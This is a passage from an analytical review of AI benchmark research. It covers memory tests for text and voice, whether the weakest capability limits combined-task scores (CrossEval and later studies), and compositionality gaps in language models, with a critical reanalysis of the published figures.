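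An average across tasks can also rank two models in the opposite order from a single task, even when neither uses a memory system. Given the full history, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 41% across the six tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35%. On the absence task, however, Sonnet scored 34% and GPT-4.1-mini scored 3%. GPT-4.1-mini's higher average came mainly from exact recall, where it answered every question correctly and Sonnet answered half correctly.

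Old and new values can also interfere with each other even when nothing else depends on them. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with histories that contain an average of 86 updates, drawn from simple stories, dialogues, Wikipedia edits and changes to software. Across seven systems, accuracy was 47.5% on questions about the latest value and 21.0% on questions about an earlier one, such as what an article stated two edits ago. Accuracy averaged 26.5% on questions that combined several values. Systems need to keep earlier values to answer many of these questions, but keeping every version makes the right one harder to find.

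Lee and colleagues also found that the benefit of memory systems depended on the material. On the simple stories, which average 300 tokens, memory systems scored 9.9% higher than systems that read or searched the original text. On the other three sources, which average 86,000 to 274,000 tokens, they scored 3.0% lower. If the four sources had equal weight, the overall difference would be close to zero. The sources differ in content as well as length, so it isn't clear that length caused the reversal.

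### Memory for voices and sounds

*VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant's memory of spoken conversations by crossing four kinds of evidence with four memory operations. The evidence is what someone said, who said it, how they said it (for example, hesitantly), or what was audible in the background. The operations are retrieving something from one session, combining several sessions, tracking changes over time, and declining to answer when the evidence is missing. The benchmark covers 15 of the 16 combinations. It omits retrieving what someone said in one session because that would mostly test transcription.

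The researchers wrote 799 questions and generated synthetic speech for the conversations. To check that the kinds of evidence differed, they replaced the audio with a perfect transcript. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score then fell from 46.2% to 4.4% on questions about voices, delivery and background sounds, but only from 75.9% to 71.0% on questions about words.

Fifteen models that accept audio took the test. With histories of 32,000 tokens, they had these average scores on two of the operations:

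| | What was said | Who said it | How they said it | Background sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sessions | 41.8% | 43.1% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Tracking changes | 44.5% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Difference in points | +2.7 | −23.1 | −23.3 | −24.0 |

Tracking was about as easy as combining when the changes were in the words, but much harder for the other three kinds of evidence. For each of those three, the tracking score relative to the combining score was about 26 points lower than it was for words (an interaction of about −26 points). Stretching the score scale could remove this pattern only if tracking is in fact somewhat harder than combining for words too.

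Average scores for each operation almost completely hide how much tracking depends on what is being tracked. With histories of 8,000 tokens, the averages were 35.0% for combining and 33.2% for tracking, so the two look about equally difficult. But across the ten models that could also handle the longest histories, tracking scores at 8,000 tokens were 57.3% for words, 3.3% for delivery and 2.2% for background sound.

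Sethu and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble maintaining and updating information carried by sound, but at least part of the result has simpler explanations. The models scored only 8.8% on retrieving something from one session by its vocal delivery and 13.5% by its background sound, so they often lacked the information needed to track a change. Some combining questions, such as whether two conversations had the same background sound, also have yes-or-no answers, which are easier to guess than an ordered list of sounds.

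VoxMem also shows that history length can interact with the type of evidence when losses are measured in points but not when they are measured as a share of the original score. Each question appears in four nested histories, from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the same evidence. From the shortest history to the longest, the ten models lost 14.3 points on spoken words and 5.9 on vocal delivery, but they kept about 70% of their original score on both. They lost fewer points on vocal delivery because they started at 19.6%, compared with 48.0% on spoken words.

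As in RUMBA, unanswerable questions favour some systems that do badly on other questions. Models correctly declined about 34% of the unanswerable questions about delivery and background sound, but only 20% of those about words. Sethu and colleagues attribute the difference to models being unable to find the acoustic evidence even when it is there. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.0% overall and Ultravox, an open model, scored 21.3%. Gemini correctly declined 67.7% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 12.0% of the others correctly, while Ultravox's figures were 22.3% and 21.1%. A model that declined every question would have scored 16.3% overall.

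## Does the weakest capability set the limit?

If the weaker of two capabilities always determined the score on tasks that need both, an evaluator could predict combined scores from separate ones, and a developer would know which capability to improve first. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Law of the Weakest Link* that language models behave roughly like this. Their benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven capabilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use (such as browsing the web or running code) and long context (working with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens).

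CrossEval tests seven individual capabilities and seven of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers chose the pairs partly for how often they occur in real users' requests. Annotators wrote or translated 100 prompts for each capability and each tested pair. For example, finding the ten-year trend in Tokyo's rainfall and explaining the answer step by step takes both web browsing and reasoning.

Experts rated 4,200 sample answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o then rated new answers by comparing them with three of these samples for each prompt, and the researchers converted the average ratings to a scale of 1 to 100. The scores measure the average quality of the answers, not the share that were correct. The 17 models all date from 2024 and developers have long since replaced them, but the published table is detailed enough to test the rule.

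### Two examples and 58 scores

| Model | Weaker component | Stronger component | Average of the two | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Image recognition: 51.00 | Reasoning: 56.81 | 53.9 | 49.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tool use: 47.90 | Reasoning: 69.31 | 58.6 | 51.74 |

Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.1 points below its weaker component. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.8 points above its weaker component but 17.6 points below its stronger one, so its good reasoning did little to make up for its weak tool use.

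In 58 cases, a model's two component scores differed by more than 3 points. Zhong and colleagues report that 38 of the combined scores fell below both components and 20 fell between them, nearer the weaker one. (A recount from the published table gives 37 and 21.) The lower component score overestimated the combined score by 2.2 points on average, while the mean of the two components overestimated it by 6.0. The lower score is the better predictor, but combined scores below both components contradict a strict rule that the combined score equals the lower one. If the combined questions were no harder than the separate ones, such scores would mean that combining capabilities itself reduces performance.

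### Harder combinations or harder questions?

Most of CrossEval's combined prompts are new questions, not combinations of the component prompts. Annotators aimed for the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts everywhere, but a "hard" coding question about a whole software repository may simply be harder than a "hard" coding question about one function. All the models answered the same prompts, so if one set was unusually hard, it would lower all their scores together. The results do differ sharply by pair:

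| Pair | Cases | Below both | Between | Average distance from the weaker component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context and coding | 11 | 11 | 0 | −6.2 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | 8 | 7 | 1 | −6.9 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 13 | 8 | 5 | −1.0 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | 7 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Coding and reasoning | 8 | 4 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2.7 |
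| Tool use and coding | 3 | 0 | 3 | +4.1 |

The Spanish pairs offer the fairest comparison, because their prompts are translations of the reasoning and image prompts. Translation lowered the reasoning score by an average of 1.6 points across all 17 models, and the image score by 0.6 points across the 12 models tested on images. These drops are far smaller than the 6 to 7 points in the first two rows of the table, so harder questions may explain much of those larger gaps. Alternatively, Spanish may add little difficulty for models that already handle it well.

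Combining skills plausibly lowers performance in itself when a task involves images. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune, 2025) reports that every model tested did worse when it solved a task directly than when the researchers made it apply the two necessary skills one after the other.

The Spanish pairs also make the "law" look stronger than it is. They supply 25 of the 58 cases, and Spanish was the stronger component in all 25. A model that understands Spanish well should score about the same on translated reasoning questions as on the originals, whichever rule of combination is correct. Models with poorer Spanish are more informative, and the three with the lowest Spanish scores lost between 3.5 and 7.6 points when the reasoning questions were in Spanish. Spanish was still their stronger component, so under a strict minimum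 rule their limited Spanish would not have lowered their scores. The pattern isn't fully consistent, though, because Llama 3.1 405B lost 4.8 points despite a good Spanish score.

Chance could account for many of the smaller shortfalls. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the difference between two averages of 100 ratings has a margin of error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. Only nine combined scores fall further than that below the weaker component, and eight of those are in the first two rows of the table. The result also depends on the judge, since combined scores cluster slightly below the weaker component when GPT-4o is the judge and slightly above it when Claude is.

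Zhong and colleagues also compare the average score on single capabilities, 65.72, with the average on pairs, 58.67. These averages cover different mixes of tests and models. English counts towards the first average but is in none of the pairs, reasoning is in four pairs, and only the three Llama models have a score for tool use alone. Comparing each pair's score with the average for its own two capabilities reduces the gap from 7.1 points to 5.6. Most of the remaining gap comes from the two pairs with the largest shortfalls.

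### Raising one capability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tested what happens when one capability improves, which a static table cannot show. They chose Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had especially large gaps between their scores on capabilities tested separately and in combination. For these models, they wrote system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before the user's request) designed to improve reasoning, image recognition or Spanish. GPT-4o revised each prompt over 100 rounds, using the tested model's answers on CrossEval and the evaluations of those answers.

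| Model and target of the prompt | Image recognition | Reasoning | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, no prompt | 51.00 | 56.81 | 49.88 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, reasoning | 50.01 | 59.66 | 46.42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, image recognition | 54.71 | 55.45 | 54.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no prompt | 56.81 | 63.25 | 51.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, reasoning | 62.50 | 66.71 | 54.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, image recognition | 63.00 | 59.91 | 51.61 |

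Claude 3 Haiku's results largely fit the weakest-link rule. The image prompt raised its score on image recognition, its weaker capability, by 3.7 points and its combined score by 4.6, even though its reasoning got slightly worse. The reasoning prompt improved reasoning, its stronger capability, but lowered image recognition by a point, and the combined score fell by 3.5.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception to the weakest-capability rule when given the image prompt. Its image recognition improved so much that reasoning became its weaker capability. The lower of the two scores rose from 56.81 to 59.91, but the combined score hardly changed.

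In ten cases across both models and all three pairs, one component improved while the other declined. The combined score moved in the same direction as the initially weaker component in nine of them. But that component was image recognition in all ten cases, so the experiment cannot show whether the combined score followed it because it was weaker or because of something particular to images. In five of the ten, the combined test was also just the image test in Spanish.

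The experiment also doesn't distinguish the minimum rule from the product rule. Suppose a model has success rates of 50% and 70% on two components, for a product of 35%. Raising the weaker rate by 10 points increases the product to 42%, while raising the stronger one by the same amount increases it to 40%. Improving the weaker capability is therefore slightly better even under the product rule. A better test would improve the stronger capability while leaving the weaker one unchanged, which should make no difference under a strict minimum rule. None of the prompts did this cleanly. The Spanish prompts, for example, slightly lowered both models' Spanish scores and raised their image scores by 2.6 and 5.1 points.

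### Adding more demands

CrossEval tests only two capabilities per task, so it can't show whether performance keeps falling as a task requires more of them. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) tests this in text-to-image systems, with 1,140 prompts that require different combinations of counting, spatial relationships, relative size, colour, emotion and written text. Human annotators also judged whether each image was cohesive, meaning free of extra arms, floating objects and similar faults.

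The prompts have three difficulty levels, which allow up to two, three or five objects. At each level, accuracy usually fell as the number of required skills rose. So a generator that can draw two blue cups is more likely to make mistakes if the picture must also include a sign with specified wording.

Each level sets only an upper limit on the number of objects, so prompts that require more skills may also contain more objects, and the design does not completely separate the two. The researchers checked whether longer prompts were responsible. They defined a prompt's compositional load as the number of objects plus the number of requirements, counting some requirements once for each object they apply to. A rise of one standard deviation in load was associated with a fall of 0.36 standard deviations in counting accuracy, while prompt length had almost no effect. Load also mattered for colour,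 size, spatial relationships and text, but had no clear effect on emotion or cohesiveness. The study used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the systems generated the images again.

In a combined task, a model can score much higher on some skills than on its weakest one. When prompts required every skill, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 96% on colour, 70% on counting and 68% on cohesiveness. But a user who needs an image with no mistakes is much less likely to get one. If the rates for the six skills other than text applied to whole images, and failures were independent, only about 28% of images would get all six right.

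Language models show a similar pattern when they have to follow many instructions at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Each model was asked to write texts that met between one and 12 constraints, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. Programs checked every constraint, so no AI judge could affect the scores. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured by testing each one alone, did not vary significantly with the number in the prompt.

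With k constraints, the average chance of meeting any one of them was close to 72% × 0.922^(k − 1). It fell to about 41% with eight constraints. This decline is inconsistent with a strict minimum rule, under which adding an easy constraint should not make the others harder to meet. But part of the decline may come from the writing task, since each constraint leaves fewer acceptable ways to phrase the text.

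The models met all eight constraints only 5.7% of the time. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The minimum rule would hold only if failures overlapped heavily, so the product rule fits better here, but it has to use each model's own rates on those constraints. Raising the overall average of 41% to the eighth power gives only 0.08%, which is too low because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, still met all the constraints at least half the time when there were six.

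### Tests of newer models

The closest thing to a repeat of CrossEval on newer models is Skill²-Bench, which He, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*. Its 300 tasks have two to ten steps each. Consecutive steps come from different domains, and later steps depend on earlier answers. For example, a model might derive a mathematical result and then use it to plan a schedule. The researchers compared models' accuracy on each domain's steps in these tasks with their accuracy on single-skill questions.

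| Model | Logic, alone | Logic, mixed | Planning, alone | Planning, mixed | Five domains, alone | Five domains, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.0% | 88.8% | 67.3% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.3% | 95.3% | 58.2% | 44.5% | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.1% | 94.3% | 88.4% | 76.5% | 81.7% | 76.3% |

All three models lost about 5 points on average, and planning dropped the most. But GPT-5.5 still got 95.3% of logic steps right in tasks that also required skills it was much weaker at. Poor performance on one part of a task therefore doesn't necessarily reduce performance on the other parts to the same level.

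These scores give credit for each correct step. If a two-step task counted only when both steps were right, GPT-5.5 could score at most 44.5% on tasks combining planning and logic, given its rates in each, and would score 42.4% if its failures in the two were independent.

The separate scores also did not show which combinations would reduce accuracy most. Claude Opus 4.7 did relatively well on science, yet its accuracy fell more when it switched into or out of science than when it switched into or out of any other domain. He and colleagues attribute some failures to models continuing with the previous step's skill and form of answer, such as giving a short number when the next step asks for a long passage. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a language model rewrote the questions to fit a shared scenario, and a mistake in one step can cause mistakes in later ones.

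*STaD* reports a case in which the small model with weaker component skills did better on the whole task. Granite2B solved 83.1% of the GSM8K maths problems and Qwen3B solved 80.4%, but Granite2B averaged 0.62 on the separate skills, compared with Qwen3B's 0.74. Granite2B had particular trouble extracting quantities from text, which Qwen3B did reliably.

Combining tasks can also lower performance when none of the parts is weak. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put unrelated questions into one prompt, using only questions that the model had answered correctly all three times it was asked them alone. With ten graduate-level science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points. Models lost little or nothing on two sets of questions that require little reasoning.

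The researchers attribute the losses to models reasoning less about each question when questions are grouped. In a typical case, reasoning per question was proportional to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions, so a question in a group of ten received about 29% as much reasoning as it did alone. The losses were largest on questions that needed long reasoning.

### Between the average and the minimum

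A cleaner test of the weakest-link rule keeps the questions the same and changes only the conditions. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models questions that required two documents out of 18, and varied where those two appeared. On one set of questions, Ministral-8B scored 29.7% when both were near the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. When one was in each place, it scored 21.5%, which is below the 24.2% average of those two scores. The researchers call this the "Weakest Link Effect".

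The product rule fits about as well. Suppose the model has a chance *a* of noticing a document near the beginning, a chance *b* of noticing one in the middle, and a chance *s* of answering correctly once it has noticed both. If these chances are independent, the score should be *a*²*s* when both documents are near the beginning, *b*²*s* when both are in the middle, and *abs* when they are split. The split score is then the square root of the product of the other two, which is 23.6% for Ministral-8B. The actual score lies between this and the minimum of 18.7%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the minimum rule predicts 28.2% and the product rule 31.7%, and the model scored 30.1%.

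The weak link also largely disappeared when a model could reason before answering. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B did at least as well with all 18 documents as other tests showed it could with only the two it needed. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the largest models.

An evaluator doesn't have to choose a single rule in advance. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula with an adjustable setting, τ, that runs from averaging to the weakest link. For each capability that a task requires, they calculate a margin, m, which is the system's level minus the level the task demands. With K capabilities, they combine the margins into one number:

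z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

Here α is a constant, and a standard S-shaped curve converts z into a probability of success. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 2 units and falls short of another by 1, and α is zero. When τ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins and the probability of success is 62%. When τ is 1, the probability is 41%. When τ is very large, only the weaker capability counts and the probability is 27%.

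Prunty and colleagues set τ to 1 after testing how well their method recovered the known capabilities of simulated systems. They generated the simulated answers with the same formula, so the test doesn't show which value of τ fits real tasks, a question they leave to future work. No value of τ can represent extra difficulty from combining capabilities, because z never falls below the value that the weakest capability would give by itself. To reproduce the results of Vasileva or of Li and colleagues, the formula would need another term that grows with the number of demands.

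## Do combinations fail even when every part works?

An evaluator can avoid CrossEval's problem of unequally hard questions by splitting each question into parts. The model answers each part separately and then the whole question, and the evaluator compares the results for each question. If the model answers every part correctly but gets the whole question wrong, missing knowledge is no longer the obvious explanation.

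### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure based on this method in a paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their questions chained two facts, as in "What is the capital of the second largest country in Africa by area?" The two parts are identifying the country (the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and naming its capital (Kinshasa). Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) report in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the GPT-3 models consistently failed such questions even when they could answer both parts.

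The compositionality gap is the share of items whose parts a model solves separately, minus the share it solves when the parts are combined. Some researchers instead report a failure rate, which is the share of items the model fails when the parts are combined, out of those whose parts it solves separately. For example, suppose a model solves both parts of 80 items out of 100. It solves the combined task for 50 of these and for 5 of the other 20, perhaps because it remembers the final answers. The gap is 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points, but the failure rate is 30/80 = 37.5%.

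The failure rate is also more sensitive to luck. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of two parts right on every attempt, alone or within the whole. It solves both parts separately on 81% of items and the whole on 81%, so the gap is zero. Yet it fails the whole on 19% of the items whose parts it solved, because getting a part right once doesn't guarantee getting it right again. An evaluator who reports the failure rate therefore needs to check that the model solves the parts reliably.

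### Common sense plus arithmetic

*AgentCoMa* applies the method to everyday tasks that need a choice based on common sense and then one arithmetic operation. Experts wrote its 260 items by hand, 180 of them for the test set. In one item, a garage contains 6 hammers, 7 screwdrivers, 3 extension cords, a power drill and a leaf blower, and some of these have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. The item has three forms:

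| Form | Quantities given | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | No | Which tools go in the cabinet if it is for electrical items? | Drill, cords and leaf blower |
| Arithmetic | Yes | How many items go in if it is for the drill, the cords and the leaf blower? | 5 |
| Combination | Yes | How many items go in if it is for electrical items? | 5 |

The researchers tested 61 open models and chose 16 representative ones with 3 billion to 141 billion parameters. They also recruited 45 people with no special expertise, who worked without calculators.

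| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both parts | Combination | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 88% | 90% | 80% | 51% | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 96% | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 91% | 81% | 72% | 34% | 38 |
| People | 84% | 89% | 79% | 83% | −4 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best combined score of the 16 models, and DeepSeek-R1 8B had the largest gap. Gaps were at least as large in models trained to reason as in ordinary models.

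Different people answered the parts and the whole, so the 79% figure for humans doesn't measure how often one person solved both parts. But people can't solve both parts more often than they solve the harder one, which they did 84% of the time. Even if they solved both parts that often, the human gap would be less than 2 points.

A second step alone is not enough to produce a gap. The researchers split two older benchmarks into parts in the same way. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the average gap was under 1 point. On Bamboogle, where both steps are factual, models solved both parts separately for 53% of items and the full question for 52%. Models had solved both parts in only 19% of their Bamboogle failures, compared with 74% of their AgentCoMa failures. The MultiArith comparison is less informative than it looks, because models answer nearly all of its questions correctly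 and may have been trained on some of them, as they have been public since 2015.

Among the ten larger models, 83% of failures on the combined task were on items where the model had solved both parts. These failures made up roughly 32% of all items and about 36% of items with both parts solved. The 32% is higher than these models' average gap of 26 points because they sometimes failed a part but got the whole right.

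### Possible causes

Combined questions are longer than the common-sense questions, and the extra text might distract a model. To test this, the researchers added the quantities to the common-sense questions without changing what they asked. Average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%. The smaller models lost the most accuracy. One 8-billion-parameter model lost 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 2. Even if the full 7-point average loss applied to the combined questions, it would leave more than 20 of the 29 points unexplained.

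The researchers suggest that models treat the combined questions as pure arithmetic. They looked for the neurons (the small computing units inside a model) that contributed most to answering each type of question, and measured how much these sets overlapped.

| Model | Overlap of combination with arithmetic | Overlap of combination with common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 3% |
| GeneralReasoner 4B | 54% | 10% |

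The analysis covered only two small models because it takes a lot of computation. The result also has a simpler explanation. The method identifies neurons from a question together with its correct answer, and the arithmetic and combined forms have the same answer and almost the same wording. In the garage item, both contain all the quantities and end in 5, while the common-sense form has no quantities and ends in a list of tools. Some of the overlap would therefore exist even in a model that used common sense well. Comparing the combined questions that a model got right with those it got wrong would be a better test.

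The order of the steps is probably not the cause. In an extra set of only 30 items with the arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 8B solved the first step 77% of the time, the second step 70% and the full item 37%. The researchers didn't report how often it solved both steps separately, but those scores imply a rate between 47% and 70%, which is 10 to 33 points higher than its rate on the full items.

### Commercial models

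The researchers also ran a preliminary test of commercial models, without reporting how often each model solved both parts of the same item. The limits on joint success from probability theory still allow a range for each gap:

| Model | Common sense | Arithmetic | Combination | Possible gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 68% | −20 to 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 68% | 0 to 16 |
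| o1 | 80% | 84% | 60% | 4 to 20 |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 72% | 4 to 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 67% | 25 to 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 71% | 15 to 21 |

The two Gemini models clearly had a gap. The OpenAI results are much less certain because they come from an early set of only 60 items. With so few items, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and GPT-4o may have had no gap.

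All of these models are now old. In October 2025, the *AgentCoMa* leaderboard listed only the 16 open models from the paper, and there appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026. Other tests suggest that newer models still score lower when tasks mix skills, but the drops are far smaller than 29 points. GPT-5.5 and its rivals, for example, lost 5 points on Skill²-Bench.

### Facts that a model reliably knows

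AgentCoMa put each question to each model once, so some of the solved parts may have been lucky. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, used a stricter method that they call a double gate. Take the question of whether the telephone or powered flight came first. The model goes through three stages:

1. It has to give the date of each invention correctly under several different wordings, which shows that its knowledge is stable.
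2. It has to answer each sub-question correctly on its own.
3. It answers the whole question, which counts only if the model has passed the first two stages.

Of the cases that would have passed on sub-questions alone, between 15% and 44% failed the stability check. Removing them lowered the models' measured failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

Yu and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that were about equally accurate on single facts. The first test used pairs of historical events more than 50 years apart. A larger test used 360 short questions built from facts that several models could recall.

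| Model | Stable on single facts | Failed, first test | 95% interval | Failed, 360 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0–18% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 4–30% | 10.8% |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 27–68% | 16.4% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise the 47-point difference in the first test and attribute it to training, because Qwen3 learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for correct answers), while DeepHermes learned by imitating written reasoning. But the difference shrinks to 16 points on the larger set. On a harder set with overlapping time intervals, DeepHermes failed 40% of the questions and Qwen2.5 failed 50%, which reverses their order. Qwen3 failed only 3% of those but 21% of a set that mixed history with science. There is fairly good evidence that stable knowledge doesn't guarantee a correct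 combination, but only weak evidence about which kind of training produces better combinations.

The grading also makes the failure rates too high. An AI judge marked the answers, and in a sample weighted towards disputed cases it accepted only 57% of the answers that a human accepted. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures and attributed 70 to scoring or formatting.

They then trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on questions about two and four events. Its failure rate on four-event questions fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its knowledge of single facts hardly changed. However, the model may have been tested on the questions it trained on, because the 120 training questions are exactly as many as the benchmark contains at those two lengths. This weakens the evidence that combining facts is a separate ability that training can improve. The failure rate fell less on longer questions,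 which the model had not trained on, from 78.9% to 59.5% with six events and from 81.1% to 74.2% with eight.

### Skills that a model learned separately

The digit experiments in *When Skills Fail to Compose* allow more control because the skills are short blocks of input vectors trained one at a time. The paper compares two ways of running a pair of skills that had never been trained together. With one call, the model receives both blocks and must produce the final result immediately. With two calls, it applies the first skill and writes out the result, which becomes the input for the second. The paper repeats the test with skills that edit the name or total in a short record.

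| Task and base model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Three other combinations of task and model gave similar results. The 88.2% includes one set of skills whose training partly failed, and excluding that set raises the figure to 98.1%. The models could perform both operations in the right order, but almost never in one call.

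The same digit skills did work in one call, with a median of 100%, when their partner was an operation that the model had encountered while learning them. But in the replacement test, swapping in an equally accurate version of a familiar partner usually broke the combination. Training had evidently fitted the skills to particular partner blocks rather than to the operations those blocks perform.

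It is doubtful how far this applies to ordinary prompts. The blocks were fragile even when used alone. In 63 of 66 cases, a gap of 20 empty positions between a block and its input removed the block's effect from at least 80% of outputs. Skills written as text did better. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter model written procedures with worked examples, one call scored within 10 points of two calls on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits, including 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields.

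### Does writing out the steps solve the problem?

The two-call results suggest that all of these failures may occur only because the models had to answer at once, without writing down an intermediate result. Current models normally write out their reasoning on hard questions, so a test that stops them from doing so would exaggerate the problem.

Models are bad at combining facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last is a question about someone's birth year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the question removed most of that advantage. Earlier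 work reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the intermediate fact internally but then don't use it.

Size alone does not remove the difficulty either. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a two-step task, such as going from a book to its author's birth year, and asked for the next answer directly. On items where the model could do each step, the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) failed the combined task 72% of the time and the largest (405 billion) failed 39% of the time, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion.

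Reasoning models did better on the same tasks. DeepSeek-R1 failed 31% of the items whose steps it could do, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. OpenAI's o4-mini failed 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Khandelwal and Pavlick say they can't tell what caused the improvement between the OpenAI models, because the company doesn't disclose how the two differ.

Yu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning fixed 23 of 32 failures on questions about four or more events. It cut the failure rate to 4% on ranking events by date, but the model still failed 53% of questions about which events came after a given one. Asking Qwen2.5 to think step by step lowered its failure rate on four-event questions from 69.8% to 39.3%. The rate on two-event questions was 12% either way, although Qwen2.5's usual prompt already asked for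 a few sentences of reasoning.

Language models can in principle combine facts silently. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) closed the gap in a small GPT-2-like model by changing only how the training data presented single facts. Models also don't always need the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite showed up in its internal state before the answer did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. A correct answer to a combined question therefore doesn't prove that the model combined the parts.

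The reply is largely right for chains of simple facts, where written steps prevent much of the failure. It holds less well for harder problems. Wang and colleagues broke maths problems into steps and gave six models a plan of the steps, then the answers to those steps as well. On 33–48% of problems, a model could solve every tested step but still failed the whole problem with both kinds of help. Removing suspected grading errors lowered this to 24–37%.

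Those shares are a poor guide to maths problems in general, because the researchers chose problems that a small model could solve in steps but not as a whole. The shares also seem to overstate how often models genuinely fail to combine steps, though such failures do exist. Some of the plans left out a necessary step. The researchers rechecked 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures to combine, and another 8-billion-parameter model, given the plan and the answers, solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers.

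### Inability or the wrong format?

A model that fails a combination in one format may succeed in another, so a single failure doesn't show that the model can't combine the parts. Yu and colleagues checked that Qwen2.5 knew the facts, then gave it the same 122 questions in three formats. It answered 26% correctly when the prompt asked for brief reasoning in marked sections, 20% when the prompt asked only for a marked answer, and 16% in plain text. Most of the difference came from the model declining to answer, which it did on 3%, 25% and 46% of questions, respectively. It gave the same final answer in all three formats on only 24 of the 122 questions.

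In the most extreme cases, the format accounts for the entire gap. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) played recordings of two spoken questions to models that accept audio. In the separate test, the model answered both questions. In the combined test, it had to answer only the question identified by a cue, such as the speaker's gender or rain in the background. Accuracy fell in 39 of 40 settings, by an average of 26.7 points.

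The researchers scored every answer twice. One method accepted only what the model put between the required tags, and the other used GPT-4o-mini to find the intended answer anywhere in the response. These are the results for one model, MiniCPM-o, on maths questions:

| Cue | Scoring | Separate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | Strict | 88.5% | 26.3% |
| Speaker's gender | Lenient | 88.7% | 93.3% |
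| Speaker's emotion | Strict | 88.5% | 15.2% |
| Speaker's emotion | Lenient | 88.7% | 55.3% |

With gender as the cue, strict scoring shows a gap of 62 points, but MiniCPM-o picked the right question and solved it nearly every time. It lost points because it didn't put the answer where it was told to. With emotion as the cue, a gap of 33 points remains even under lenient scoring. Much of that gap comes from picking the wrong question, since the model identified the right recording by emotion only 68% of the time.

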